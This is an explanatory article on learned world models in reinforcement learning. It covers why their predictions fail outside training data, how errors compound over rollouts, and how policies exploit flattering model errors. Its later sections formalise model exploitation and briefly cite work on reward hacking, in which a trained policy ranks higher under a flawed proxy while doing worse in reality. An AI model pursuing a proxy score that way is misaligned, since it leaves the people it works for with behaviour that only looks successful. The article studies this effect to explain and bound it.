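# Learned world models outside their training data: why predictions fail and how to judge generated samples

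## What a learned world model is and what lies outside its data

A learned world model is a function, fitted to recordings of past behaviour, that predicts what will happen next when a robot, vehicle or game-playing program takes a given action. Engineers use it as a simulator to generate artificial experience, which a controller can learn from alongside the recordings. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards, and now extends to large video generators. The model's weakness is that it returns a prediction for any input, including situations the recordings don't cover, and its bad predictions have the same format as its good ones.

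*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus across AI subfields on what a world model is or what it should predict. Model-based reinforcement learning uses the term in a narrower sense, which is the one relevant to generated training data. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that separate such a model from an ordinary predictor: it predicts the effect of a particular action, it can run for many steps on its own output, and its predictions are used to make decisions.

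### The basic terms

A *state* s describes the situation at one moment. An *action* a is what the agent (the robot or program) does in that situation, and a *reward* r is a number that scores the result. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Recorded data consist of transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state s′. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

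A *value estimate* is a learned prediction of that total. The common form, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The value of a state and action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, an older tutorial whose definitions are still standard). A learning algorithm can therefore improve an estimate from a single transition, without waiting for the task to end, but each estimate then depends on another estimate, the one at the next state.

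The world model, also called a dynamics model, supplies the next state and often the reward:

(ŝ′, r̂) = f(s, a)

The hats mark predictions. A *rollout* is a chain of predictions in which the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and that state becomes the next input, so an early error can grow over later steps. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" for sequences from the real environment and "rollout" for imagined ones. Each step of a rollout is a *generated sample*, a transition that the model produced and nobody observed.

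### The generate-and-train loop

The classic arrangement is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. In its modern form the loop has four steps.

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the transitions.
2. A learning algorithm fits the model to the stored transitions.
3. The model generates rollouts, often starting from recorded states.
4. The policy and its value estimates learn from recorded and generated transitions together.

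The fourth step makes no distinction between the two sources. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update for Q-learning, a standard way of learning values:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the possible next actions a′, and α sets the size of the correction. The formula is the same whether s′ came from a sensor or from the model. By default, the book's sample program makes ten generated updates for each real one, so one real transition supports a lot of learning. But a single wrong entry in the model can also push a value the wrong way many times.

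The model in that sample program is a lookup table, and the program samples only pairs of states and actions that the agent has already tried. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that in a deterministic world, one-step samples from such a table amount to replaying old recordings. This protects the program from new prediction errors. A neural network, or any other fitted function, can produce new transitions, which is why people use one, but those transitions can be wrong where data is missing.

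A wrong sample can do more damage if the agent doesn't return to the real environment during training. In Dyna the agent does return, so it will eventually encounter the real outcome and can correct a policy built on a false prediction. *Offline reinforcement learning* doesn't allow this correction, because the policy is trained on a fixed set of recordings with no new interaction. Once deployed, such a policy tends to visit situations that differ from the recorded ones. A difference between what a model was trained on and what it later has to handle is called a *distribution shift*.

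### Why use a model, and how large it is

Real interaction is often slow, expensive or dangerous. Levine and colleagues were thinking of robots, health care and self-driving cars, where trial and error can break equipment or hurt people. In *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics*, Kaundinya, Zheng and colleagues (2026) worked with a 30-centimetre silicone arm that bends when air fills its chambers and wears out with repeated use. They recorded 2.2 hours of movement, in which the arm held 400 random settings for 20 seconds each. They then fitted a model to the recordings and trained a policy inside it for 3 hours. They extrapolated that the same training on the real arm would have taken 3 years. The policy ran on the real arm without further tuning.

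Their model describes the arm's motion with six coordinates and has only 6,924 parameters, the numbers adjusted during fitting. Fitting it took 5 minutes, compared with 13 hours for a recurrent neural network and 100 hours for a transformer. The policy trained on it tracked moving targets with 40% less error than policies trained on either network. At least where physics supplies a compact description, a small model can be a better training environment than a large one.

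Video world models have only images, not a list of joint positions, so they need extra parts. For *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model with 350 million parameters and three parts. An encoder compresses each frame into a code, a dynamics model predicts the next code from the current one and the action, and a decoder turns codes back into images. Their dataset holds 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks. Commercial models are larger. According to O’Shei's (2026) short blog post, *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 checkpoints have 16 billion parameters, and one of them predicts video frames directly from 59 robot joint values.

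The two kinds of model also fail differently. When a small state-based model errs, it predicts a position a few centimetres off. A video model can generate a sharp, convincing picture of something that would never happen, which Hansen and Wang call a *hallucination*. In one of their examples, the model is shown an unfamiliar maze and reproduces it with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of another maze from its training data. A route planned from that picture could run into a wall in the real maze.

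### What counts as outside the data

The *support* of a dataset is the set of states and actions that it covers. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it state by state. The supported actions at s are those whose recorded frequency there exceeds a small threshold ε:

supp(s) = { a : Pr(a | s) > ε }

At a state that never occurs in the data, this set is empty. For continuous quantities, the definition has to be loosened somewhat, because no exact position ever recurs. A common remedy is to estimate how dense the recordings are around a point and set a cut-off, so the edge of the support depends partly on the cut-off chosen.

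A sample can fall outside the training data in several ways. The simplest is a familiar state with an unfamiliar action. For example, thousands of hours of ordinary motorway driving show cars travelling at speed but never making a full-lock turn, so a model trained on them has no data on what that turn would do. Methods for offline learning have mostly focused on this case.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that unfamiliar states deserved more attention than they were getting. An agent can end up in one because it took an action the data don't cover, because the environment is random, or because something external, such as wind or a person, pushed it. In an unfamiliar state, every action is untested, even those that are routine elsewhere. A generated rollout can also reach unfamiliar states by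 continuing beyond what the recordings cover.

The subtlest case is a new combination of familiar parts. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this case. In one of its base tasks, Push-T, an agent pushes a block to a target, so whenever the recorded agent is far from the block, it is moving towards it. In the variant, Avoid-T, the agent must stay clear of the block. Each position and each movement occurs in the Push-T recordings, but moving away while far from the block is rare. This case overlaps with that of the unfamiliar action, because an action that is missing at one state may be common at another. But checking states and actions separately doesn't detect a new combination of them, and the AnyGoal tasks are designed to pass such checks.

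How much a new combination increases prediction error depends on the physics. Nam and colleagues gave some of their models the true physical state to rule out misread images as the cause. Error still rose when the agent had to handle objects, often by a factor of ten to a thousand. It rose far less in tasks of free movement, and sometimes not at all, probably because free movement follows the same simple rule everywhere, whereas contact changes the rule. Being outside the support is therefore a reason to doubt a prediction, but a poor guide to the size of its error.

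### A corridor with an unseen wall

In a constructed example, an agent stands in a corridor at position s and chooses a move a between −1 and 1. Its true next position is s + a, except that a wall stops it at 7. The training data cover moves from the whole range, recorded at positions 0 to 5 with no task set. No recorded move could end beyond 6, so none reaches the wall. The model fitted to these data predicts s + a, which matches every recording exactly.

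The agent gets a task only afterwards. It starts at position 5 and receives a reward of 0.5 for reaching position 2 or below, or 1 for reaching position 9 or above. The task ends at the first reward. The reward rule is known, so the model only needs to predict positions. In the model, four full steps to the right earn 1, but in the real corridor the agent can earn at most 0.5, by taking three full steps to the left.

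| Position | Move | True next position | Model's prediction | Data at this position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 6 | +1 | 7 | 7 | no |
| 6.5 | +1 | 7 | 7.5 | no |
| 7 | +1 | 7 | 8 | no |
| 8 | +1 | none: the agent can never be at 8 | 9 | no |

The training data cover all the moves in the table, but not the positions from just above 5 onwards. At 6 the model is outside its support but still exactly right, because the rule of free movement still applies there. At 6.5 the same formula is wrong by half a unit. By position 8 the rollout has entered a place that does not exist, so the prediction has no true outcome to match.

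### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) draws the usual distinction between *aleatoric* uncertainty, which reflects randomness in the process itself, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which reflects a lack of knowledge about the process. If the corridor floor were slippery, so that each step landed up to 0.1 either side of its target, the scatter would be aleatoric. More recordings would not remove it, but a model could learn its size. Uncertainty about the wall is epistemic, because the corridor is perfectly predictable to anyone who knows the wall is there.

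In real equipment such as the soft arm, noise is usually mixed with effects the model hasn't learned. The arm's valves lag behind the commanded pressure and fluctuate around it. A better model might capture the lag, but much of the fluctuation may be noise. A score meant to flag missing data should increase only with what the model hasn't learned. If it also increases with noise, it will wrongly flag regions that are well recorded but noisy.

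Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more data do not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, as textbooks usually say they do. In Young's construction, all the data come from one region, where outcomes are coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the outcome in a second region. A million samples from the first region leave the uncertainty about the second at exactly one bit, but a single sample from the second removes it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from somewhere else would reduce.

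The wall in the corridor example is of the latter kind. No number of further recordings between 0 and 5 would reveal it. Even a full step right from 5.5, which is outside the recorded range, would end at 6.5, as the model predicts. A full step right from 6.5 would reveal the wall by ending at 7 instead of 7.5.

### Nothing to compare with

People usually measure a model's error by holding back some recordings, predicting them, and comparing the two. This works inside the support. In the corridor, the held-back recordings also come from positions 0 to 5, so the model would pass with an error of zero. Nam and colleagues point out that accuracy on the training distribution does not determine how a model should extend beyond it, and that two models that agree on all the data can disagree on everything else.

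Ni and colleagues likewise note that a limited dataset is compatible with many possible environments that share the recorded transitions and differ elsewhere. A corridor with a wall at 7, one with a wall at 6.5, and one with no wall all fit the illustrative data perfectly. Preferring the open corridor because s + a is the simplest formula is an often sensible assumption, but the data cannot confirm it. The Physical Intelligence Team adds that the gaps in a fixed training set may include safety-critical failures and rare faults.

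When a generated sample lies outside the data, there is no recorded outcome to compare it with, so it can only be judged indirectly. One can measure how much separately trained models disagree on the prediction, or how far running it backwards ends from where it started. Both measures are proxies for the prediction error and are useful only to the extent that they rise and fall with it. Measuring the error itself requires the real interaction that the model was meant to save.

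## Why predictions fail where data are missing

A learned model is unreliable outside its training data because training corrects its errors only on that data. This matters because a policy reaches situations the data don't cover as it improves, and the model's errors there build up over a rollout.

### Training does not constrain the model elsewhere

To fit a model f, a learning algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce a training loss, usually the average squared distance between the predicted and the recorded next states:

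loss(f) = (1/N) Σ ‖ f(sᵢ, aᵢ) − s′ᵢ ‖²

The sum runs over the N recorded transitions and nothing else. Take any function g that equals zero at every recorded state and action, and add c times g to the model. The loss stays the same for every number c, while the predictions away from the data can change without limit. In the corridor illustration, where the recordings cover positions 0 to 5, one such family is

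f_c(s, a) = s + a + c · max(0, s − 5)

Every member has a loss of zero. For a full step right from position 7, the member with c = 0 predicts 8 and the member with c = 10 predicts 28. The member with c = −0.5 correctly predicts 7, but from position 6 it predicts 6.5 instead of 7.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) holds that the training objective, by definition, does not determine performance on other distributions, because it estimates error from in-domain data alone. The practical consequences extend well beyond world models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined systems for medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction, among others, and found that in each area the same training procedure could produce models that did equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently in use.

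### How a network fills the gap

Where data are missing, a network's predictions depend in practice on its architecture and the way it learns. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied a plain feedforward network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. They proved that the network's predictions approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin, so it cannot continue a quadratic, a cosine or a square root beyond its training range. The proof assumes two layers and an idealised form of training, but in experiments the predictions of networks with other depths and widths also approached straight lines, almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

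Even when the true function is linear, the network needs data on all sides of the origin to extrapolate it reliably. Errors were much larger when Xu and colleagues held one input constant or let some inputs take only positive values. A robot that always carries the same load during recording would produce data with one such constant input.

Other architectures extrapolate differently. Networks with tanh units, which level off at both ends, can continue a tanh curve if the training range is wide enough. Two-layer networks with quadratic units can continue a quadratic, but four-layer ones fail. In general, a network extrapolates well when its built-in shape matches the true function. Choosing that shape takes knowledge of the domain or a lot of searching.

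The obvious difficulty in physical prediction is contact. If a network is trained only on free motion, nothing in its data teaches it to stop predicting a straight line where a wall or a grasp changes how objects move. The corridor model s + a behaves the same way.

### The policy moves away from the recordings

One policy collects the recordings. Learning then produces a new policy, which is useful only if it acts differently, and different actions lead to different states. A low error on held-back recordings therefore shows only that the model is accurate on states the old policy visited.

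*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect by training a model on data from one policy, improving the policy further without retraining the model, and checking the model's error on each intermediate version. The error grew as the policy moved away from the original, but it grew more slowly for models trained on more data, so extra data from one policy also improved predictions for similar policies.

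If the agent collects new data after each round of policy improvement, the model's predictions only have to hold up under one round of change in the policy. In offline learning, the data stay fixed, so the policy's behavior keeps moving further from them. In the corridor, the recorded agent moves at random between positions 0 and 5, but a policy trained to reach position 9 has to leave that range. The shift is worse when the model's errors make it overestimate rewards, because training then steers the policy toward those errors. This is known as model exploitation.

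### How errors compound

Suppose the model and the real environment start from the same state and receive the same actions. Write s_h for the true state after h steps, ŝ_h for the predicted one, and e(h) for the distance between them. Two assumptions are enough for a bound:

- At every state and action, the model's one-step error is at most ε.
- If two input states lie a distance d apart, the model's predictions for them under the same action lie at most L · d apart. The smallest such L is the model's *Lipschitz constant*.

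The error after one more step has two parts, an old error that passes through the model and a new one that the model adds:

e(h + 1) ≤ ‖ f(ŝ_h, a_h) − f(s_h, a_h) ‖ + ‖ f(s_h, a_h) − s_(h+1) ‖ ≤ L · e(h) + ε

Starting from e(0) = 0, this gives at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two, and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. Summing the series gives the worst case:

e(h) = ε (L^h − 1) / (L − 1)

For L = 1 the formula becomes hε. The table shows the worst case for a one-step error of ε = 0.01.

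| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

If L is below 1, old errors shrink with each step and the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − L). With L = 1.1, the error after 50 steps can be more than a thousand times the one-step error.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a general version that also covers random environments. In that theorem, L is the smaller of the model's constant and the environment's. The paper also shows that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so the figure of 11.6 can occur.

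Errors in real rollouts don't always grow this way. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models in simple simulated environments. MoSim's error was relatively low in the short term but grew exponentially with the horizon, while the errors of the other three models changed less. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and was then easy to predict.

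### The corridor, step by step

Of the theorem's assumptions, the first fails outside the support of the training data. It requires a one-step error of at most ε at every state and action, but training reduces only the average error over the recordings. In the corridor illustration, the agent starts at position 5 and always takes a full step right.

| Step | Model's prediction | True position | Rollout error | One-step error from the true position |
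|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The held-back recordings give ε = 0, so the formula gives a rollout error of 0 at any length, but the true error after four steps is 2. The derivation is sound; this model has L = 1, so one-step errors add up, and the last column sums to 2. The mistake is to use an ε measured between 0 and 5 for a step taken from 7.

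One can also derive the bound from the environment's Lipschitz constant and the one-step errors at the *predicted* states. That doesn't help here, because one predicted state is the impossible position 8, where the one-step error is undefined.

### From state errors to return errors

An error in the predicted state matters to a policy only if it changes the reward. The *simulation lemma*, which goes back to work by Kearns and Singh published in 2002, converts one-step errors into a bound on the error in predicted return. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that at every state, and for every policy, the model's next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε_T (the sum of the absolute differences) and its expected rewards by at most ε_R. Then

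| V − V̂ | ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here V is a policy's true expected return from a state, and V̂ is the return that the model predicts. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Transition errors are multiplied by the square of this horizon, because a wrong state also affects the rewards that follow. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are less serious than transition errors.

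The bound becomes useless quickly. With γ = 0.99 the largest possible return is 100. If ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.01, the bound is already 49.5, and at ε_T = 0.03 it is 148.5, more than any two returns can differ. Lobel and Parr traced this to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at each step until the shares add up to more than the whole. They followed the overlap between the true and the predicted distributions instead, and obtained

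| V − V̂ | ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For the same two cases this gives 33.1 and 59.8. No smaller bound can hold under these assumptions, because a simple case reaches it. In that case, the real agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but the model gives it a probability of 0.005 per step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. The true return is 100 and the model predicts 66.9, about a third less.

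Like the compounding bound, the lemma assumes that the error is small at every state. At the corridor's wall, the model puts all its probability on position 8 when the true position is 7, so ε_T takes its maximum value of 2. Lobel and Parr's bound then allows an error of 99 out of 100. The measure is also crude for deterministic models, because it would treat a prediction of 7.001 as just as wrong as a prediction of 8. This is one reason Asadi and colleagues measured how far the predicted distribution is from the true one.

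Other versions of the lemma don't require accuracy everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the one-step error over the states and actions the policy visits inside the model, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) sums it along the policy's real trajectory. These requirements are more reasonable, but training doesn't meet them either, because it controls the error only on states the *old* policy visited.

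### The branched-rollout bound

Janner and colleagues proposed to limit the damage by keeping rollouts short. In a *branched rollout*, the model starts from a state that the old policy reached in the real environment and runs the new policy for k steps. Dyna's one-step samples are the case k = 1. Their bound on the new policy's true return η is

η ≥ η_branch − 2 r_max [ γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π / (1 − γ) + k (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ) ]

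Here η_branch is the return under the branched scheme and r_max is the largest reward. The model error ε_m is averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy visits. The policy shift ε_π is the largest difference at any state between the old and new policies' action probabilities. Both are measured by total variation, which is half the sum of absolute differences and so lies between 0 and 1.

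The bound is smallest at k = 0, so taken literally it implies not using the model at all, as Janner and colleagues themselves pointed out. Lengthening the rollout from k to k + 1 steps lowers the first two terms by a total of γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) but raises the third by (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ), which is always larger.

They therefore gave a second bound, which uses the model's error ε_m′ on the states that the *new* policy visits:

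η ≥ η_branch − 2 r_max [ γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m′ / (1 − γ) ]

Now an additional step is worthwhile as long as ε_m′ is smaller than γ^k ε_π. If γ = 0.99 and ε_m′ is half of ε_π, the best length is 69 steps. This result depends on ε_m′, which can't be measured from old recordings because they don't contain the new policy's states. Janner and colleagues estimated it by extending the trend they had measured for gradually changing policies. That is reasonable while the policy stays close to fresh data, but there is no such trend to extend to a place like the corridor's wall. The first bound doesn't need this estimate, but it is no more useful there. A policy that always steps right has nothing in common with random movement, so ε_π = 1 and the deduction exceeds any return the agent could earn.

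The theory also doesn't quite fit the algorithm. According to *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (2020), the proof of the first bound assumes that each later state depends on only one earlier model rollout, although several contribute to it in the algorithm. The case for short rollouts therefore rests more on experiments. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse policies, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

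Those lengths applied to models from 2019. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) made long rollouts workable by normalising the network's internal features, which caps how far a prediction can move in one step. The distance from the starting state then grows at most linearly with the number of steps. This prevents predictions from exploding, but predictions within the cap can still be wrong. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that longer rollouts gave better robot policies over the range it tested, possibly because more of them reached a successful end state and earned a reward. A comparison model trained differently produced severely corrupted predictions by step 100. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reviews the available remedies and concludes that none eliminates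 compounding error.

### When the recordings show only good behaviour

Recordings of skilled behaviour lack data on most actions, because at each state they mostly contain only the one an expert would take. If the recorded action is always a = π(s), a model that ignores its action input and predicts the result of π(s) has exactly the same training loss as one that has learned what actions do. Nam and colleagues prove this for next-state prediction, and Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove it for predicting success or failure. The proofs show only that the training loss does not rule out such a model. Both studies, which appeared in October 2026, also tested whether real models come close to it.

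Xu, Hu and colleagues examined four published robot models from two families, Cosmos Policy and Ctrl-World. Their main test used LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They took successful demonstrations and altered the actions from some point on, for example by loosening the grip, releasing the object too early or tilting the wrist. They then ran each altered sequence in the simulator to see whether it failed. This gave 484 failures and 1,196 successes. Cosmos Policy also predicts a value for the outcome, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as a predicted success.

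The published model predicted success for 79% of the failures. Its average value was 0.601 for failing sequences and 0.603 for their successful counterparts. Its AUROC, the chance that it gave a randomly chosen success a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.497, no better than guessing.

The team also tested Ctrl-World on a real robot arm that had to pick up and place a cup, after adapting the model to the scene with only successful demonstrations. For 65 of 71 failed attempts, the predicted final image was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure probably overstates the problem, because in a separate set of 15 failures, 13 predictions counted as successes by this measure, but only 8 looked like successes to a majority of human raters.

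A lack of contrast between successes and failures that share a starting point seems to be a large part of the cause. The LIBERO model's original training data included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records, and its optimism was still 78% after it was shown those failures more often. Adding 242 altered sequences that failed and 580 that succeeded reduced its optimism to 30% and raised the AUROC to 0.74, with the same architecture and training objective. In a matched comparison, 140 failures made by altering demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the values of successes and failures, against 0.014 for 140 ordinary failures of the robot's own policy. These two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the shared starting point may not explain the whole difference. However, the model trained with the added sequences mistook 38% of real successes for failures, compared with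 31% for a control model trained equally long on the original data.

The AnyGoal benchmark of Nam and colleagues tests the same weakness through new goals. It has eight variants of four base tasks, with 400 episodes for each variant. Using only the base tasks, the researchers trained five image-based world models and three simpler predictors that received the true physical state. They then measured prediction error and had each model plan 25 steps at a time. The table compares one model of each kind on Push-T and its variants. It shows each model's error over five environment steps, relative to the same model's error on Push-T.

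| Task | Error, true state | Successful plans, true state | Error, images | Successful plans, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 1 | 93% | 1 | 85% |
| Avoid-T: keep away from the block | 1.2 | 100% | 1.4 | 27% |
| Stack-T: turn the block the opposite way | 476 | 71% | 8.0 | 46% |
| Anti-goal: push the block away from the target | 52 | 81% | 4.8 | 57% |

The factor of 476 overstates the change, because the error on the training task was only 0.000005. The model still planned successfully in 71% of cases. On Avoid-T, the image model's error barely rose, yet most of its plans failed. The size of an increase in prediction error can therefore be a poor guide to how much less useful a model has become for planning.

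Nam and colleagues tested directly whether the model ignored actions. They kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others from a fixed set, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. The prediction changed less in regions where the expert nearly always did the same thing, such as on the approach to the block. This is consistent with the proof, although low sensitivity alone doesn't make a prediction wrong.

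### Inside the support

Good coverage doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. A model can still fit the recordings badly, or fit them well but be of little use for choosing actions.

One AnyGoal task comes close to testing this. In TwoRoom, an agent moves between two rooms, and in the variant it follows a triangular route. Only the agent's position changes, and all the positions occur in the training data, so every image is familiar. Prediction error stayed about the same or fell for all five image-based models, but planning success dropped for three of them, from 90% to 73%, from 89% to 81% and from 76% to 62%. The other two stayed at 100%. The test is imperfect because some combinations of position and movement may still have been rare in training.

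The robot models also failed in familiar settings. Only 53 of the 484 failures in the LIBERO-Goal test came from demonstrations missing from the original training data, so the model had usually seen the scene and the successful version of the movement. Adding data of the right kind didn't always help. The repair data used by Xu, Hu and colleagues included 32 failures in which the arm shook during contact, recorded on the same ten tasks as the test. On new failures of that type, the repaired model's AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.52 for the control model.

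## How policies exploit errors in generated samples

A policy trained on generated samples can do much worse than expected from the model's average error, because training favours behaviour that the model overrates. Training steers the policy towards behaviour that errors make look better than it is and away from behaviour they make look worse. Model exploitation can therefore occur even when most of the model's predictions are good.

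### Why optimisation selects flattering errors

Suppose ten plans are each worth 0.5 in reality, and the model's estimate of each is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal chance. Each estimate's expected error is zero. But an algorithm that picks the plan with the highest predicted return will pick an overestimated one whenever there is one, which happens 99.9% of the time. The expected error of the chosen plan is therefore almost +0.1, compared with +0.05 if there were only two plans. Policy training compares far more than ten alternatives, and where data are missing, a single large overestimate is enough to mislead it.

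Write V(π) for the real return of a policy π and V̂(π) for the return the model predicts. Let π* be the best policy in reality and π̂ the best in the model. Because V̂(π̂) is at least as large as V̂(π*),

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The left side is the return lost by using the model to choose a policy. The first bracket is the amount by which the model underestimates the best policy's return, and the second is the amount by which it overestimates the chosen policy's return. Accurate predictions for good behaviour reduce only the first bracket. Held-back recordings measure the model's error on the policy that collected the data, which appears in neither bracket.

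### The corridor's worthless plan

In the corridor illustration, the agent starts at position 5 and the model misses the wall at 7. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward on the first step counts in full and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9.

| Plan from position 5 | Return in the model | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| Four full steps right, for a reward of 1 | 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729 | 0 |
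| Three full steps left, for a reward of 0.5 | 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.405 | 0.405 |

The plan that scores higher in the model earns nothing in reality. An agent that follows it earns 0.405 less than it would have with the better plan, even though the model scores that plan exactly right. In the inequality above, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 0.729.

Q-learning on generated samples finds the same plan by working backwards. It gives a step to the right a value of 1 at position 8, then 0.9 at 7, 0.81 at 6 and 0.729 at 5. Only the last two transitions of the plan are wrong, but they determine what the agent does at position 5, where the model is accurate.

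A policy that changes in small steps drifts the same way. Suppose the agent goes right from position 5 with probability p and left otherwise, and then keeps going in that direction. Its expected return is 0.405 + 0.324p in the model and 0.405 − 0.405p in reality. At p = 0 the two are equal. Every increase in p raises the predicted return and lowers the real one, so training pushes p towards 1.

### A definition based on ranking

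The phrase "model exploitation" became common after 2018, but roboticists had described controllers that took advantage of flaws in simulators as early as the 1990s. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, gave the effect a formal definition. Two transition models T and T′, such as the real environment and a learned model of it, are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

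J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Here J is the expected discounted return, and both models use the same rewards. In the corridor, π goes left and π′ goes right.

The definition depends only on the order in which the model ranks the policies, not on the size of its errors. If a model overestimates every policy's value by the same amount, the order doesn't change, so the error is harmless by this standard. Even a very accurate model can reverse two policies of nearly equal value.

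Skalse and colleagues had defined *reward hacking* in the same form in 2022. They held the environment fixed and defined it as a case where two reward functions, the intended one and the one actually used, rank two policies in opposite orders. They proved that any large set of policies contains such a pair, unless the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

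Their proof doesn't carry over to transition models because it relies on the return being linear in the rewards. A policy's return is the sum of R(s, a) · F(s, a) over all states and actions, where R is the reward and F is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Doubling every reward therefore doubles the return. Changing the transition probabilities changes which states the policy visits later, and so changes F itself, which makes the return nonlinear in those probabilities. Probabilities also have to stay non-negative and sum to 1, so they can't be added, scaled or negated freely as reward functions can.

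The older argument still works for policies that may change their rule over time. Most trained policies are stationary, meaning they apply the same rule at every step, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed a different proof for these.

### What the theorem shows to be unavoidable

The new proof is based on how the return changes with the policy. With finitely many states and actions, the return under any transition model is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. Such functions are smooth, and if a relation between two of them holds throughout a small region of policies, it holds for all policies.

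The change to a policy that raises the real return fastest may be in a different direction from the change that raises the predicted return fastest. If the directions differ, some small change to the policy improves one return and worsens the other, which produces a reversed pair. The corridor policy with probability p is an extreme case, because the two directions are opposite. If the directions agree at every policy, the real and predicted returns must rank all policies in the same order.

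The theorem follows from these two cases. On any policy set that contains an open region, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. An open region is a policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. The result covers the set of all stationary policies and the set of almost deterministic ones. It also covers policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, so limiting training to competent policies doesn't remove the problem.

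A finite list of candidate policies contains no open region, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For such a list, apart from a degenerate case, there is always an imperfect reward function that differs from the true one without reversing the order of any two policies, for example by giving two unequal policies the same score. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that this is not guaranteed for transition models.

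The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, another earns 0 at every step, and the third ends up in between whatever the transitions are. Every model therefore ranks the three correctly. The guarantee fails only because no imperfect ranking is possible, so the counterexample is less worrying than it sounds. It is still unknown whether a simple condition would make finite lists of policies safe in general.

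### How far ahead a model can be trusted

A reversal between two nearly equal policies costs little. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore call two models *ε-exploitable* only if, for some pair of policies, each model prefers a different one by more than ε. A reversal of this size requires the predicted return of at least one of the two policies to be wrong by more than ε. Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma limits that error, and solving their bound for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) gives the *safe horizon*

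H(ε, δ) = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions at any state and action. If the effective horizon is at most H, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies.

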